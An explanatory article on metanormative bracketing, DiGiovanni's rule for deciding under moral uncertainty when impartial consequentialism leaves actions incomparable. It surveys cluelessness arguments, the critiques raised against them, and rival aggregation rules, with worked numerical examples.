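# Metanormative bracketing as a response to radical cluelessness

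## Why an impartial altruist may be unable to compare any two actions

Metanormative bracketing is a rule for choosing under moral uncertainty, when someone gives weight to several conflicting views about what matters and how to decide. Anthony DiGiovanni proposed it in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, posted on 29 October 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It adapts a rule from *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a September 2025 working paper by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé. The earlier rule sets aside those consequences of an act whose balance is indeterminate. Metanormative bracketing instead sets aside whole normative views, each a package of moral theory, principles for forming beliefs, and decision theory. When some views make two options incomparable, the rule drops those views from that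 choice and follows the combined verdict of the others.

DiGiovanni designed the rule for impartial consequentialists who are careful about forming beliefs. Impartial consequentialists judge acts by their total effects on everyone, wherever and whenever they live, and no one can predict most of those effects. DiGiovanni argues that a careful impartial consequentialist can therefore compare hardly any two actions, not even an obviously wrong one with a harmless one. That result is *radical cluelessness*, and a view that leads to it is a *clueless view*.

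### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child goes on to do then counts among the consequences of helping. We cannot expect these effects to cancel out, because the sum of many independent steps, each as likely to go up as down, tends to drift further from zero as the steps multiply. The long-run effects almost certainly far outweigh the benefit to the old lady, and nobody can predict whether they will be good or bad overall, but this unpredictability does not by itself make the two actions impossible to compare.

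Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. If someone gives both stories the same credence (degree of belief), the pair adds nothing to the difference in expected value, so the comparison depends on the foreseeable benefit.

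*Complex* cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to think one act's indirect effects would be systematically better, real reasons to think the other's would be, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Saving children's lives changes the size of future populations, and there are arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetric, so we have no justification for splitting our credence evenly between them.

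### Ranges of expected value

If the evidence supports no particular probability, one response is to adopt *imprecise credences*. These are represented by a set of probability distributions, called the *credal set*, instead of the single distribution used in orthodox theory. Each distribution in the set assigns each action an expected value, so comparing two actions yields a range of differences in expected value.

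Under *maximality*, an agent prefers one action to another only if it has higher expected value on every distribution in the credal set. If the ranking differs between distributions, the two actions are *incomparable*, so neither is better and they are not equally good. A small improvement to one of two equally good options breaks the tie, whereas incomparable options can stay incomparable after the improvement. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen combined maximality with the overwhelming importance of indirect effects and found the result in tension with many of effective altruism's priority rankings.

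DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a deliberately awful act, kicking a puppy, which would reduce the puppy's welfare by 1 unit. With some small probability p, the kick so upsets a bystander who works on AI safety that they work harder. The extra work might lower the risk of human extinction, raising everyone else's total welfare by B units in expectation, or it might raise the risk and lower that total by B units. The credence that it raises the risk is imprecise, covering the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.7.

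If s is that credence, the expected value of kicking minus that of not kicking is −1 + pB(1 − 2s). This equals −1 − 0.4pB at s = 0.7 and −1 + 0.6pB at s = 0.2. If p is one in a million and B is one billion, then pB is 1,000 and the difference ranges from −401 to 599. Some distributions favour kicking and some oppose it, so the acts are incomparable and maximality permits both. They remain incomparable if the kick is a hundred times more painful, since the range is then −500 to 500. Maximality would forbid the kick only if the puppy's suffering exceeded 600 units. The example also works with much smaller numbers, since the range for the original kick crosses zero once pB exceeds about 1.7.

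The expected value of kicking depends on which admissible distribution is used. Relative to doing nothing, it is −1 if s is 0.5, +99 if s is 0.45, and −101 if s is 0.55. Across all admissible distributions, it ranges from −401 to 599. One could object that the far-future possibilities widen the spread of outcomes but leave the average at −1, so kicking is still worse than doing nothing. But the average is −1 only if s is exactly 0.5, where the far-future effects cancel out, and the person has no grounds for singling out that distribution.

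DiGiovanni thinks the puppy case is complex, and he seems to be right, though Greaves's treatment of trivial acts might suggest that it is simple and that 0.5 is the right number after all. Cruelty tends to provoke outrage, and leaving a puppy alone has no matching tendency, so the possible effects of the two acts are not symmetrical. That leaves the question of whether more AI safety work helps on balance, and the considerations on each side differ in kind.

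### The unawareness argument

The example stipulates a wide interval. The argument that real credences about the far future are this wide rests on *unawareness*, which means that people have only a coarse idea of some possible outcomes and no idea at all of others. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, June 2026), a forum post that summarises and defends this argument, restates it as three premises.

The normative premise is that one is justified in preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds only if one has reason to "expect", in some sense, that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would assign A the higher expected value. It is not enough for A to look good by some rule of thumb.

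The conceptual premise is that if someone's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no argument for expecting their idealised self to rank action A above, below or level with action B. The premise has two parts, one against using precise expected values and one against always forcing a best guess.

The empirical premise is that unawareness makes everyone's understanding that coarse for any pair of actions. So nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. Other considerations, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide a choice, and metanormative bracketing relies on this.

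The evidence for the empirical premise is partly historical. Effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed whether an intervention seemed good or bad, and DiGiovanni infers that more such discoveries will probably follow. Nobody has had practice with the mechanisms that matter most, such as the development of superintelligence or the course of a civilisation spread through space. People also think of interesting hypotheses more readily, so the ones they consider are a biased sample.

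One objection is that the unknown effects should cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that ignorance of their net direction is no reason to think them exactly symmetric, and that discovering a new possible consequence should change one's beliefs about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. Another objection is that no two actions are really incomparable, because everyone has to choose something. But having to choose does not give anyone an impartial reason for the choice. A third is that intuitions about the total good are worth following if they are even slightly better than chance. The reply to this objection is less decisive. DiGiovanni argues that there is no direct evidence that these intuitions track the truth, and that it is unclear how to weigh the indirect evidence that they do against the biases that may shape them.

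The worry that the argument proves too much is harder to dismiss. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting reasons and outcomes nobody has thought of, as Greaves noted, and most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. DiGiovanni proposes that our understanding is too coarse when the comparison between two actions changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Ordinary projects with local aims can avoid this problem, because people understand the mechanisms and have succeeded in similar cases before. This threshold is principled, but deciding which side of it a given decision falls on takes judgement. DiGiovanni reports feeling relatively confused about the normative premise and the case against best guesses, and asks critics to focus on those.

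### Chappell's charge of scepticism

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), Richard Chappell argues that the conclusion discredits the premises. He likens the argument to radical scepticism about the external world. No argument will force the sceptic to give in, but other people can reasonably keep their beliefs. Chappell finds it more credible that starting a nuclear war would be worse in prospect, impartially considered, than that three contestable philosophical premises are all true, so he concludes that we should reject at least one of the premises.

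Chappell mainly doubts the conceptual premise. DiGiovanni treats it as arbitrary to settle on a precise credence. Chappell thinks this confuses how one should arrive at a credence with which credence the evidence warrants. The evidence may warrant an exact credence even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. On this view, much of what is called cluelessness is ordinary difficulty, where the question is hard but someone might still reasonably reach a conclusion. Real cluelessness, as Chappell understands it, means that nobody could realistically do so, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni does not need a claim that strong. He holds that actions are incomparable unless there is an argument to the contrary, so a specific argument could still show that a particular pair is comparable.

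A commenter answered Chappell by inventing an "Anti-Richard", who weighs the same considerations and judges that nuclear war would be impartially good. The survivors might build a more peaceful and resilient civilisation, or aliens with better values might inherit the space that humans would have occupied. The commenter asked why we should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure can settle such a question, and that the same challenge would undermine trust in induction. The commenter responded that human judgement about cliffs has been corrected, because people who misjudged them died, whereas nothing has ever corrected a judgement about the effects of nuclear war over the entire future.

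The rejoinder weakens the analogy with scepticism but does less against the comparison of confidence, which DiGiovanni answers separately. Nobody directly perceives that one act has better total consequences than another. The verdict consists in weighing possibilities, so we should be no more confident in it than in the weighing. Nuclear war is also abhorrent for many reasons besides its effects over all time, and the intuition may reflect those reasons.

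Chappell also offers a positive principle, *value correlation*, which holds that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to be good in the long run. On this principle, the puppy's pain is some evidence of further harm. But Chappell presents the principle as a default that other evidence can defeat. A person with imprecise credences could accept it as one consideration among many and still have a range of expected values that crosses zero.

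If Chappell is right, impartial consequentialism already condemns nuclear war and puppy-kicking, so there is much less need for a rule that sets aside views that give no verdict. If DiGiovanni is right, the bracketing rule can still reach the same practical verdicts, because other moral views forbid these acts and impartial consequentialism gives no verdict in their favor.

### Ruling actions out by randomising

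The three premises were the target of an essay contest. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Toby Tremlett and Will Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes, with up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique. The contest received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*). The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, withheld the large prize and said that their minds had not changed significantly. This is weak evidence about the argument, because DiGiovanni wrote it and the other two had published on the same problem. One of the two second prizes went to a defence of a version of consequentialist bracketing, the rule that sets aside beneficiaries for whom the balance of effects is indeterminate. The other two winning essays challenge the step from imprecise beliefs to the conclusion that an impartial altruist cannot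 compare actions.

Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) won first prize. Suppose someone is so clueless about a proposition X that their credal set includes probabilities for X below 0.01 and above 0.99. They can bet on X, bet against it, or save one life for certain. The table gives the expected number of lives saved by each of these options, and by a fourth, at three probabilities of X.

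| Option | X has probability 0.005 | X has probability 0.5 | X has probability 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 lives if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 lives if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 life for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin to pick one of the two bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet beats the sure life on every distribution, so under maximality the sure life is incomparable with each of them. But the sure life is not best on any distribution, and Thornley finds it plainly wrong to choose it, which counts against the normative premise. The coin toss is worth 50 lives whatever the probability of X, so it beats the sure life on every distribution and is preferable even under maximality. More generally, call an action *nowhere-optimal* if it is not best on any distribution in the credal set. Under standard technical conditions, some randomised mixture of the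 other options beats any such action on every distribution. Nothing beats an action on every distribution if that action is uniquely best on at least one. Thornley's rule for clueless people is therefore to avoid nowhere-optimal actions and feel free to choose any action that is uniquely best on some distribution.

It is less clear whether anyone can identify nowhere-optimal actions in practice. Thornley's example was a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. To be the best available act, it would have to be better than giving $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection on one's present evidence could show that. A commenter pointed out that this only rules out $5 being strictly best, since it might tie with $4.99 and $5.01. Thornley conceded that comparing an action with its close variants fails as a test, at least as stated. The remaining test is whether ideal reflection could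 rank an action at least joint first, which is much harder to determine.

The puppy case illustrates what the argument could show. Suppose we add a third option, encouraging the bystander to work harder, which has the same one-in-a-million chance of success but doesn't involve the kick. This is better than kicking by exactly 1 unit on every distribution, so kicking is ruled out. But we can't yet conclude that encouraging the bystander is better than doing nothing, or that doing nothing is better than kicking. Outside the toy model, encouragement also has unforeseen effects of its own, so the difference between encouraging and kicking is no longer exactly 1 unit.

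In the judges' published comments, Clifton praised the argument but objected that being uniquely best on one distribution is weak support for an action, because the same action may be terrible on another. In the discussion under Thornley's essay, he also raised a doubt about randomising. Someone who prefers the coin toss to the sure life knows that they will lose this preference once the coin has landed, whichever way it lands. Thornley agreed that this is awkward but replied that avoiding it means giving up one of the argument's principles, each of which looks hard to deny.

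If a version of Thornley's argument is sound, imprecise consequentialism sometimes has a verdict, and metanormative bracketing would have less to set aside in those choices. It would not follow that the verdict should prevail. Clifton describes a choice among three acts. Common-sense morality rates the first as great and the other two as mediocre. The first is nowhere-optimal, while each of the others is uniquely best on one distribution and terrible on the distribution that favors the other. He thinks the first act should at least be permissible once both views count. Thornley agrees that it can be permissible, all things considered, even though it is wrong on impartial grounds alone.

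### Comparing by degrees

Magnus Vinding objects to maximality itself. In his joint second-placed essay, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), he accepts that an act may have to do better on every distribution to be *fully* preferred, but argues that we can have some reason to choose an act that falls short of this. Suppose a group of beings faces lifelong torture, and an available act has an expected effect somewhere between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. Under maximality, that act is incomparable with doing nothing. A tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the added nanosecond would create a strict preference for the act, even though the far stronger evidence we already had counted for nothing.

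Vinding suggests treating justification as a matter of degree. As an illustration, he gives a simple index for comparing an act with a baseline of zero. If the act's range of expected values straddles zero, the index is the sum of the two endpoints divided by the width of the range, which lies between −1 and 1. To compare two acts that each have a range, he divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths. If neither act has the higher expected value on every distribution, an act with range [−1, 100] is then better than one with range [−100, 1] to degree 0.98, whereas maximality would not rank the two.

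In the puppy case, the first index gives an unwelcome answer in favour of kicking. The range from −401 to 599 yields (599 − 401)/1,000, or about 0.2. If the top of the credence interval rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the range becomes −601 to 599 and the index falls just below zero. DiGiovanni chose the interval only for illustration, so this does not refute graded comparison in general, but it shows how much such an index depends on where the interval ends.

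DiGiovanni's objection, in a comment on Vinding's essay, centres on that dependence. When he fully accounts for unawareness, he sees no reason to think a strategy's upside is larger or smaller than its downside, so the degree of justification also becomes hopelessly vague. Vinding answered that the zone of indeterminacy would still be much narrower than under maximality, and that the best-supported strategies, such as research to improve these estimates, have stronger arguments for them than against them. DiGiovanni doubts that even those strategies avoid large side effects of unknown sign.

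The other two judges raised more formal difficulties. Mogensen noted in the published comments that maximality gives a yes-or-no answer about whether to prefer one act to another, and was unsure how a graded answer relates to it. Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both acts can reverse the midpoint rule's ranking, a bad property in a measure of which act is better. Vinding accepted that this can happen but questioned whether it is a defect, since a shared background can shift the two ranges of total value differently. Such reversals also occur only where maximality gives no ranking.

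If some graded rule survives these objections, impartial consequentialism with imprecise credences would no longer be clueless about many choices. Its verdicts on those choices would count in the combined judgement alongside those of other views. Metanormative bracketing would set it aside only where the degree of justification was too close to zero, or too vague, to favour either action.

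## Three existing rules and why they do not restore guidance

Suppose the critics' arguments fail, and a careful impartial consequentialist really cannot compare kicking a puppy with leaving it alone. They could still look for a verdict by changing which consequences count or by giving weight to other moral views. Philosophers have developed rules of both kinds, but DiGiovanni proposed metanormative bracketing because he thinks each of these rules fails in some cases.

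### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

Consequentialist bracketing keeps impartial consequentialism and imprecise credences but replaces maximality. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues 2025) develops the common-sense idea that people should act on the consequences they are not clueless about. Its main example, taken from Mogensen, is the choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children.

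Their version has three beneficiaries. The malaria gift is worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch the disease, and the wish gift is worth 1 to a sick child. The third stands for future generations, whose outcome is worth −100 if the world depletes its resources and 50 if it does not. The probability of depletion is 0.3 after the wish gift. The malaria gift changes the population size, so the credence in depletion after it is the whole range from 0.3 to 0.8.

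The wish gift is therefore worth 1 + 0.3(−100) + 0.7(50) = 6. The malaria gift is worth 10 plus something between −70 and 5, so its total ranges from −60 to 15. Since 6 lies inside that range, the two gifts are incomparable. But if we set future generations aside, the malaria gift is better, because it is worth 10 and the wish gift is worth 1.

These figures need a small correction. Future generations get 5 from the wish gift and at most 5 from the malaria gift, so the wish gift is never worse for them. The paper calls this comparison indeterminate, but by its own definition the wish gift is better for future generations. Future generations and the sick child would then form a rival group that favours the wish gift. Lowering the bottom of the credence range from 0.3 to 0.2 fixes this. The malaria gift then gives future generations anywhere between −70 and 20, so it is unclear which gift is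 better for them, and its total ranges from −60 to 30. The paper says that the specific numbers are largely unimportant, and the correction doesn't affect its point.

*Bottom-up* bracketing considers the beneficiaries one at a time, drops everyone for whom the two actions are incomparable, and compares the actions by the total welfare of the rest.

*Top-down* bracketing compares two actions by their effects on groups of beneficiaries. A *bracket-set* is any group for whom, taken together, one can compare the actions. It is *maximal* if no larger bracket-set contains it. One action ranks above another if it is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one. In the repaired donation case, the two children form the only maximal bracket-set, so both versions of the rule favour the malaria gift.

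The two versions disagree in the following case, where the credence in some event E covers the whole interval from 0 to 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A, if E happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Action A, if E does not happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Action B, if E happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Action B, if E does not happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 2 does better under A only if the probability of E is above two thirds, and person 3 only if it is below one third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops both. That leaves person 1, who gains 1 unit from A, so the rule recommends A even though B produces more total welfare whatever happens. This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option with a higher total in every possible state is better.

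Top-down bracketing favors B, because the three people taken together do better under B on every distribution. More generally, it never overturns a comparison that imprecise consequentialism already settles, because in such cases the full set of beneficiaries is itself a bracket-set and therefore the only maximal one. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it preserves these comparisons.

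Both versions can rank actions in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, because each comparison may set aside different people. The standard worry is that someone with such rankings would accept a series of trades that leaves them with a worse version of what they started with. The authors reply that the rankings apply to choices between two options, and that suitable choice rules can handle circles among three or more. For sequences of choices, they first discard every plan that imprecise consequentialism would reject at some step, then apply bracketing only to the remaining plans, none of which gives up value for nothing. They are less confident that this procedure handles research well, since it may not recommend gathering information that would change which beneficiaries one can count.

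### What counts as a separate beneficiary

The donation case groups all future generations together. In a real application, we have to divide the future into units. The verdict depends on how we divide it, which is the problem of *individuation*.

Persons are the obvious choice, but they cause trouble when trivial acts change who is conceived, as in Greaves's example. Clifton (2025) explains why in *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post that accompanied the paper. Giving to the malaria charity is better for all the happy people who would exist only if you gave, and worse for all those who would exist only if you did not. We can enlarge each group until adding anyone else would make the comparison unclear, which leaves two maximal bracket-sets that favour different actions. Top-down bracketing then ranks neither action above the other. The same happens in the puppy case, since a kick also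 changes who will be born.

Bracketing by regions of space and time gives more definite answers. A given region in the far future might contain a happy person if you donate and a different happy person if you do not. Nobody knows which is more likely, so you set the region aside and can decide based on the near-term effects. But regions do not seem to matter morally, because we care about what happens to the people in them.

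Clifton is open to the idea that regions are the best units available. He notes that in infinite ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with infinitely many people, theories based on persons also leave far more worlds incomparable than theories based on regions do. DiGiovanni is more pessimistic and thinks consequentialist bracketing still implies radical cluelessness when it uses the units with the best moral motivation.

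Fairly near effects can also conflict. Clifton's example is a campaign to reduce the consumption of animal products. It spares farmed animals terrible suffering. But farming takes up wild habitat, so less of it may mean more wild animals, and their lives may contain more suffering than happiness. Suppose the benefit to farmed animals is 10 and the harm to wild animals is somewhere between 5 and 20. The combined effect then ranges from −10 to 5, so its sign is indeterminate. The farmed animals belong to one maximal bracket-set, which favours the campaign, and the wild animals belong to another, which opposes it, so the rule gives no verdict. Clifton does not claim that the example describes any actual campaign.

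### A defence of the bottom-up version

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that placed joint second in the cluelessness competition, argues that it was a mistake to prefer the top-down version. On its view, altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the table above, person 1 could object if we chose B. Given what we believe, neither of the others has grounds to object to either action. So one person gives us a reason to choose A, and nobody gives us a reason to choose B. On this view, statewise dominance goes wrong by adding people's welfare together before asking what each of them has at stake.

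The essay supports this with a case from infinite ethics. One world has exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. In a second world, each of those people is 100 units better off. The second world also has exactly one person at every level, so the two worlds have the same distribution of welfare. Yet the second world is better for everyone. The author concludes that it matters who gets what, but acknowledges that this alone does not establish bottom-up bracketing.

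Taking persons as the units also answers DiGiovanni's earlier worry that one could divide up an action's effects in whatever way gave the desired result. The essay fixes the units in advance and considers each person's whole life, including distant or indirect effects on it. It adds that the top-down version involves arbitrary choices of its own. For example, it is unclear why a maximal bracket-set containing one person should be able to block a verdict supported by another set that contains almost everyone.

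Mogensen, one of the judges, was not convinced that concern for individuals favours A. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 units under B, which is person 3 if E happens and person 2 if it does not. Choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would get nothing. If Twiggy counts as an individual, then concern for individuals also gives a reason against A. The individuation problem therefore arises for persons too.

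A commenter raised a different difficulty, using the example of an act that provides a tasty snack now but leaves broken glass in the ground, which will injure someone in a century. The act also changes the chance of a long dictatorship after the snacker's death, but nobody can tell in which direction. The dictatorship would affect the injured person's life too, so the overall comparison for that person is indeterminate. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets that person aside and recommends the snack, even though the injury is clearly the more serious of the foreseeable effects.

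The essay's author replied that there are strong non-consequentialist reasons against leaving the glass, and was open to using moments of a person's life as the units instead of whole lives. The moment of injury would then count against the act. DiGiovanni finds moments more plausible than whole lives as the source of altruistic reasons. But using moments does not make the original problem easier, because small changes in the present also alter which moments of experience will occur.

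Clifton found the case for the bottom-up version compelling but questioned whether it could guide action. He imagined a future person, Alice, who will live happily if we choose one action and never exist if we choose the other. If never existing counts as zero welfare, Alice's welfare counts in favour of the first action, so the rule has to include her. There may be enormous numbers of people like Alice on both sides, and the balance among them is unclear. One could instead pair Alice with a counterpart who would exist under the other action, which might make the comparison for her indeterminate and allow the rule to drop her, but this fits poorly with a theory that is supposed to be about particular people.

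*Impartial Partially* agrees about counterparts and accepts that some choices remain indeterminate. When each action gives some people a reason to object and the balance is unclear, the author thinks an impartial altruist should favour neither. This position is consistent, but it gives up much of what made bracketing attractive. The essay does not try to establish how many real choices are like this, but if most involve many people like Alice, the best-motivated version of the rule leaves the altruist about where maximality did. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version, but he remained pessimistic about whether it would guide action.

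### Averaging the verdicts of several views

The other two rules leave consequentialism unchanged and add other moral views. On most of these views, kicking puppies is wrong, so one might expect them to settle the matter.

The best-known way to combine them is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss in *Moral Uncertainty*. Each view assigns every action a number for its choiceworthiness, or how strongly the view favours it. We multiply that number by the weight we give the view, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. The rule treats moral uncertainty much as expected value theory treats uncertainty about facts. It is also stakes-sensitive, since a view with little weight can determine the choice if much more is at stake according to that view.

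A clueless view assigns each action a different choiceworthiness on each distribution in the credal set, so it doesn't give a single number to include in the total. The natural extension is to calculate the total separately for each distribution and apply maximality to the results. DiGiovanni uses an example adapted from *Moral Uncertainty* to show what goes wrong with this approach.

A non-clueless view rates two actions, a and b, at 1 and 0.01. On the clueless view, their ratings depend on a credence p that can be anything from 0 to 1. There, a is worth 0.01p + (1 − p), and b is worth p + 0.01(1 − p). The table gives the ratings at p = 0 and p = 1.

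| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Non-clueless view | 1 | 0.01 |
| Clueless view, p = 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Clueless view, p = 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total with weight 0.3 on the non-clueless view, p = 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total with weight 0.3 on the non-clueless view, p = 1 | 0.307 | 0.703 |
| Total with weight 0.6 on the non-clueless view, p = 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total with weight 0.6 on the non-clueless view, p = 1 | 0.604 | 0.406 |

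If the non-clueless view, which favours a, has a weight of 0.3, then b comes out ahead at p = 1 and a at p = 0, so the actions are incomparable overall. This is *infectious incomparability*, where one view's inability to compare two actions spreads to the combined verdict. With a weight of 0.6, a comes out ahead at every value of p. But intuitively we should choose a even when the weight is 0.3, since one view favours it and the other has no verdict.

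If q is the weight on the non-clueless view, a's lead over b is 0.99[q + (1 − q)(1 − 2p)]. This is smallest at p = 1, where it equals 0.99(2q − 1), so a ranks above b on every distribution only if q is greater than one half.

The infection can be much worse when more is at stake on the clueless view. In the puppy case, the difference in expected value between kicking and not kicking ranged from −401 to 599. Suppose we give the clueless view a weight of 0.01 and give the other 0.99 to a view on which only the puppy's loss of 1 unit counts. If both views use the same scale, the combined difference ranges from −5 to 5, so kicking the puppy is still incomparable with leaving it alone. Any weight above one in 600 on the clueless view produces this result.

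MacAskill and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage. As DiGiovanni describes it, they begin with all the *coherent completions* of the incomplete view. Each completion fills in the missing comparisons with definite numbers and preserves every comparison already in the view. They then rescale the other views and all the completions so that each has the same variance, a measure of how widely its ratings are spread. Finally, they rule out any action that has lower expected choiceworthiness than some alternative on every completion.

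The rescaling prevents a view from dominating merely because its numbers are enormous. In the puppy case, it would raise the threshold from one in 600 to one half, but it cannot help once the clueless view has more than half the weight. The views in the table already have equal variance at the two extremes, and a weight of 0.3 on the non-clueless view was not enough.

Even a clueless view with less than half the weight can prevent a verdict if the other views disagree. Suppose the clueless view has weight 0.4, another view with weight 0.4 favours a, and a third with weight 0.2 favours b just as strongly. The total favours a at p = 0 and b at p = 1.

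The proposal helps people who take cluelessness seriously but think it is probably wrong. DiGiovanni thinks the arguments for impartial consequentialism and imprecise credences are strong enough to justify a high weight on a clueless view. Someone who agrees cannot reduce that weight just because the practical result is unwelcome.

### Counting approvals

A voting rule can avoid the infection. In *approval voting*, which Lee Elkin proposed in 2024 for decisions under normative uncertainty, each view approves every action it permits. An action's score is the total weight of the views that approve it.

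Suppose a clueless view has a weight of 0.9 and permits both kicking the puppy and leaving it alone. A second view, with a weight of 0.1, permits only leaving it alone. Kicking scores 0.9 and leaving the puppy alone scores 1, so the rule forbids the kick. The clueless view adds the same amount to every action's score, so the other views determine which action scores highest, however little weight they have. The rule also has the advantage of needing no common scale for comparing how strongly different views favour an action. Many views only rank actions, and nobody knows how to measure a broken promise against a unit of welfare.

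But approval voting ignores stakes. DiGiovanni illustrates this with someone deciding whether to order a meal containing shrimp, considering only the near-term effects. On one view, shrimp matter very little morally, so the diner's enjoyment makes the meal the better choice. On another, shrimp matter a great deal and eating them is a serious wrong. If the first view has a weight of 0.51 and the second 0.49, approval voting recommends ordering the shrimp.

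The two views differ only in how much shrimp matter, so it is reasonable to put them on a common scale. Suppose the meal gains 1 unit on the first view and loses 100 on the second. Its expected choiceworthiness relative to a meal without shrimp is 0.51 − 49, or about −48.5. A slight preference for the first view hardly seems enough to justify that risk for a little extra pleasure. Approval voting's answer would not change even if the loss were a million units, because it counts only whether each view permits the meal.

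A defender could reply that stakes should not count, since counting them lets extreme views with tiny weights control our decisions. Approval voting does guard against that, but it does so by treating every disagreement as equally important, even in cases like the shrimp meal, where the stakes clearly differ and nobody is being fanatical.

It is hard for a stakes-sensitive rule to keep cluelessness under one view from spreading to the overall verdict, because the rule must also count the stakes on that view, which are enormous and could favour either action. DiGiovanni suspects that this problem is general, though he allows that some other stakes-sensitive rule might escape it.

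## Applying metanormative bracketing step by step

Metanormative bracketing tries to count stakes without letting cluelessness spread, by applying a stakes-sensitive rule to only some of a person's views at a time. DiGiovanni's full procedure has five steps:

1. List the available actions and the normative views you take seriously, and give each view a weight.
2. Choose a base rule that can combine the verdicts of any group of these views.
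3. For each pair of actions, find the maximal bracket-sets. These are the groups of views that can compare the two actions when combined, and that belong to no larger group that can.
4. Rule out every action that another action *covers*, in a sense defined below.
5. Score the remaining actions by how far they win or lose against each other, and choose the one with the highest score. If the scores don't exist, all the remaining actions are permissible.

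The weights can be credences in rival theories or measures of how much each view matters within a single pluralist theory. DiGiovanni treats them as precise for simplicity, though he accepts that the case for imprecise credences may apply to them too. He also leaves the base rule open, but his examples use expected choiceworthiness, calculated separately for each distribution in the credal set.

### Two actions

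Suppose you give a weight of 0.9 to the clueless view, 0.05 to a version of consequentialist bracketing that counts only the puppy, and 0.05 to the view that you should follow your conscience. With the earlier numbers, the value of kicking the puppy minus the value of not kicking it is between −401 and 599 on the clueless view and −1 on consequentialist bracketing. Following your conscience also means not kicking the puppy, but the conscience view has no obvious scale in common with the other two.

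When we combine the clueless view with consequentialist bracketing, the weighted difference ranges from 0.9(−401) − 0.05 = −360.95 to 0.9(599) − 0.05 = 539.05. This range includes zero, so the two acts are incomparable under this combination. DiGiovanni assumes that adding conscience would not make them comparable. The only bracket-sets are then consequentialist bracketing alone, conscience alone, and the combination of the two. The combination of the two is the unique maximal bracket-set, and it forbids the kick.

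This assumption about conscience could be wrong without changing the result. If conscience opposed the kick strongly enough to outweigh the 539 units, the three views together would form a bracket-set that also forbids the kick.

### Three or more actions

One action *bracketing-dominates* another if there is at least one maximal bracket-set for the pair and every such set favours the first action. Without the requirement that a set exist, two actions that are incomparable on every view would dominate each other. As with consequentialist bracketing, the rankings can be cyclic, so forbidding every dominated action could leave no permissible action.

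The rule avoids this by forbidding only covered actions. Action A covers action B if A dominates B and everything that B dominates. When three actions dominate one another in a circle, none covers another, so the rule forbids none of them. Kollin and colleagues, who suggest the same test for consequentialist bracketing, add a slightly worse copy of one of the three. The original covers the copy, so the rule forbids the copy.

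We then score the survivors by their *margins of victory*. For each pair, we take the unique maximal bracket-set and calculate one action's lead over the other in weighted choiceworthiness. The action's margin is the smallest value of that lead on any distribution, and is negative if the action loses. Its score is the sum of its margins against every other survivor. This resembles the Borda count, a voting method that scores candidates by how they do against every rival.

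DiGiovanni's example has two views that share a scale, and a credence p that can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Action | View 1 (weight 0.01) | View 2 (weight 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 + 2,000p |
| b | 0.6 | 2,001 − 2,000p |
| c | 0 | 1,002 + 2,000p |

View 1 on its own favours a over b by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. On view 2, a's lead over b is 4,000p − 2,000, which can be anything from −2,000 to 2,000. Adding 0.004 still leaves a lead that could be positive or negative, so the two views together cannot compare a and b. They cannot compare b and c either, because view 1 alone favours b by 0.006 and b's lead over c on view 2 runs from −3,001 to 999.

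In the comparison between c and a, however, p cancels out, so view 2 favours c by exactly 1,001. View 1 favours a by 1. With both views counted, c therefore leads by 0.99(1,001) − 0.01 = 990.98.

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. No action is covered, so the rule compares their scores. Action a scores 0.004 − 990.98, or about −991, b scores 0.006 − 0.004 = 0.002, and c scores 990.98 − 0.006, or about 991. The rule selects c, which seems right because its one victory is much larger than the others.

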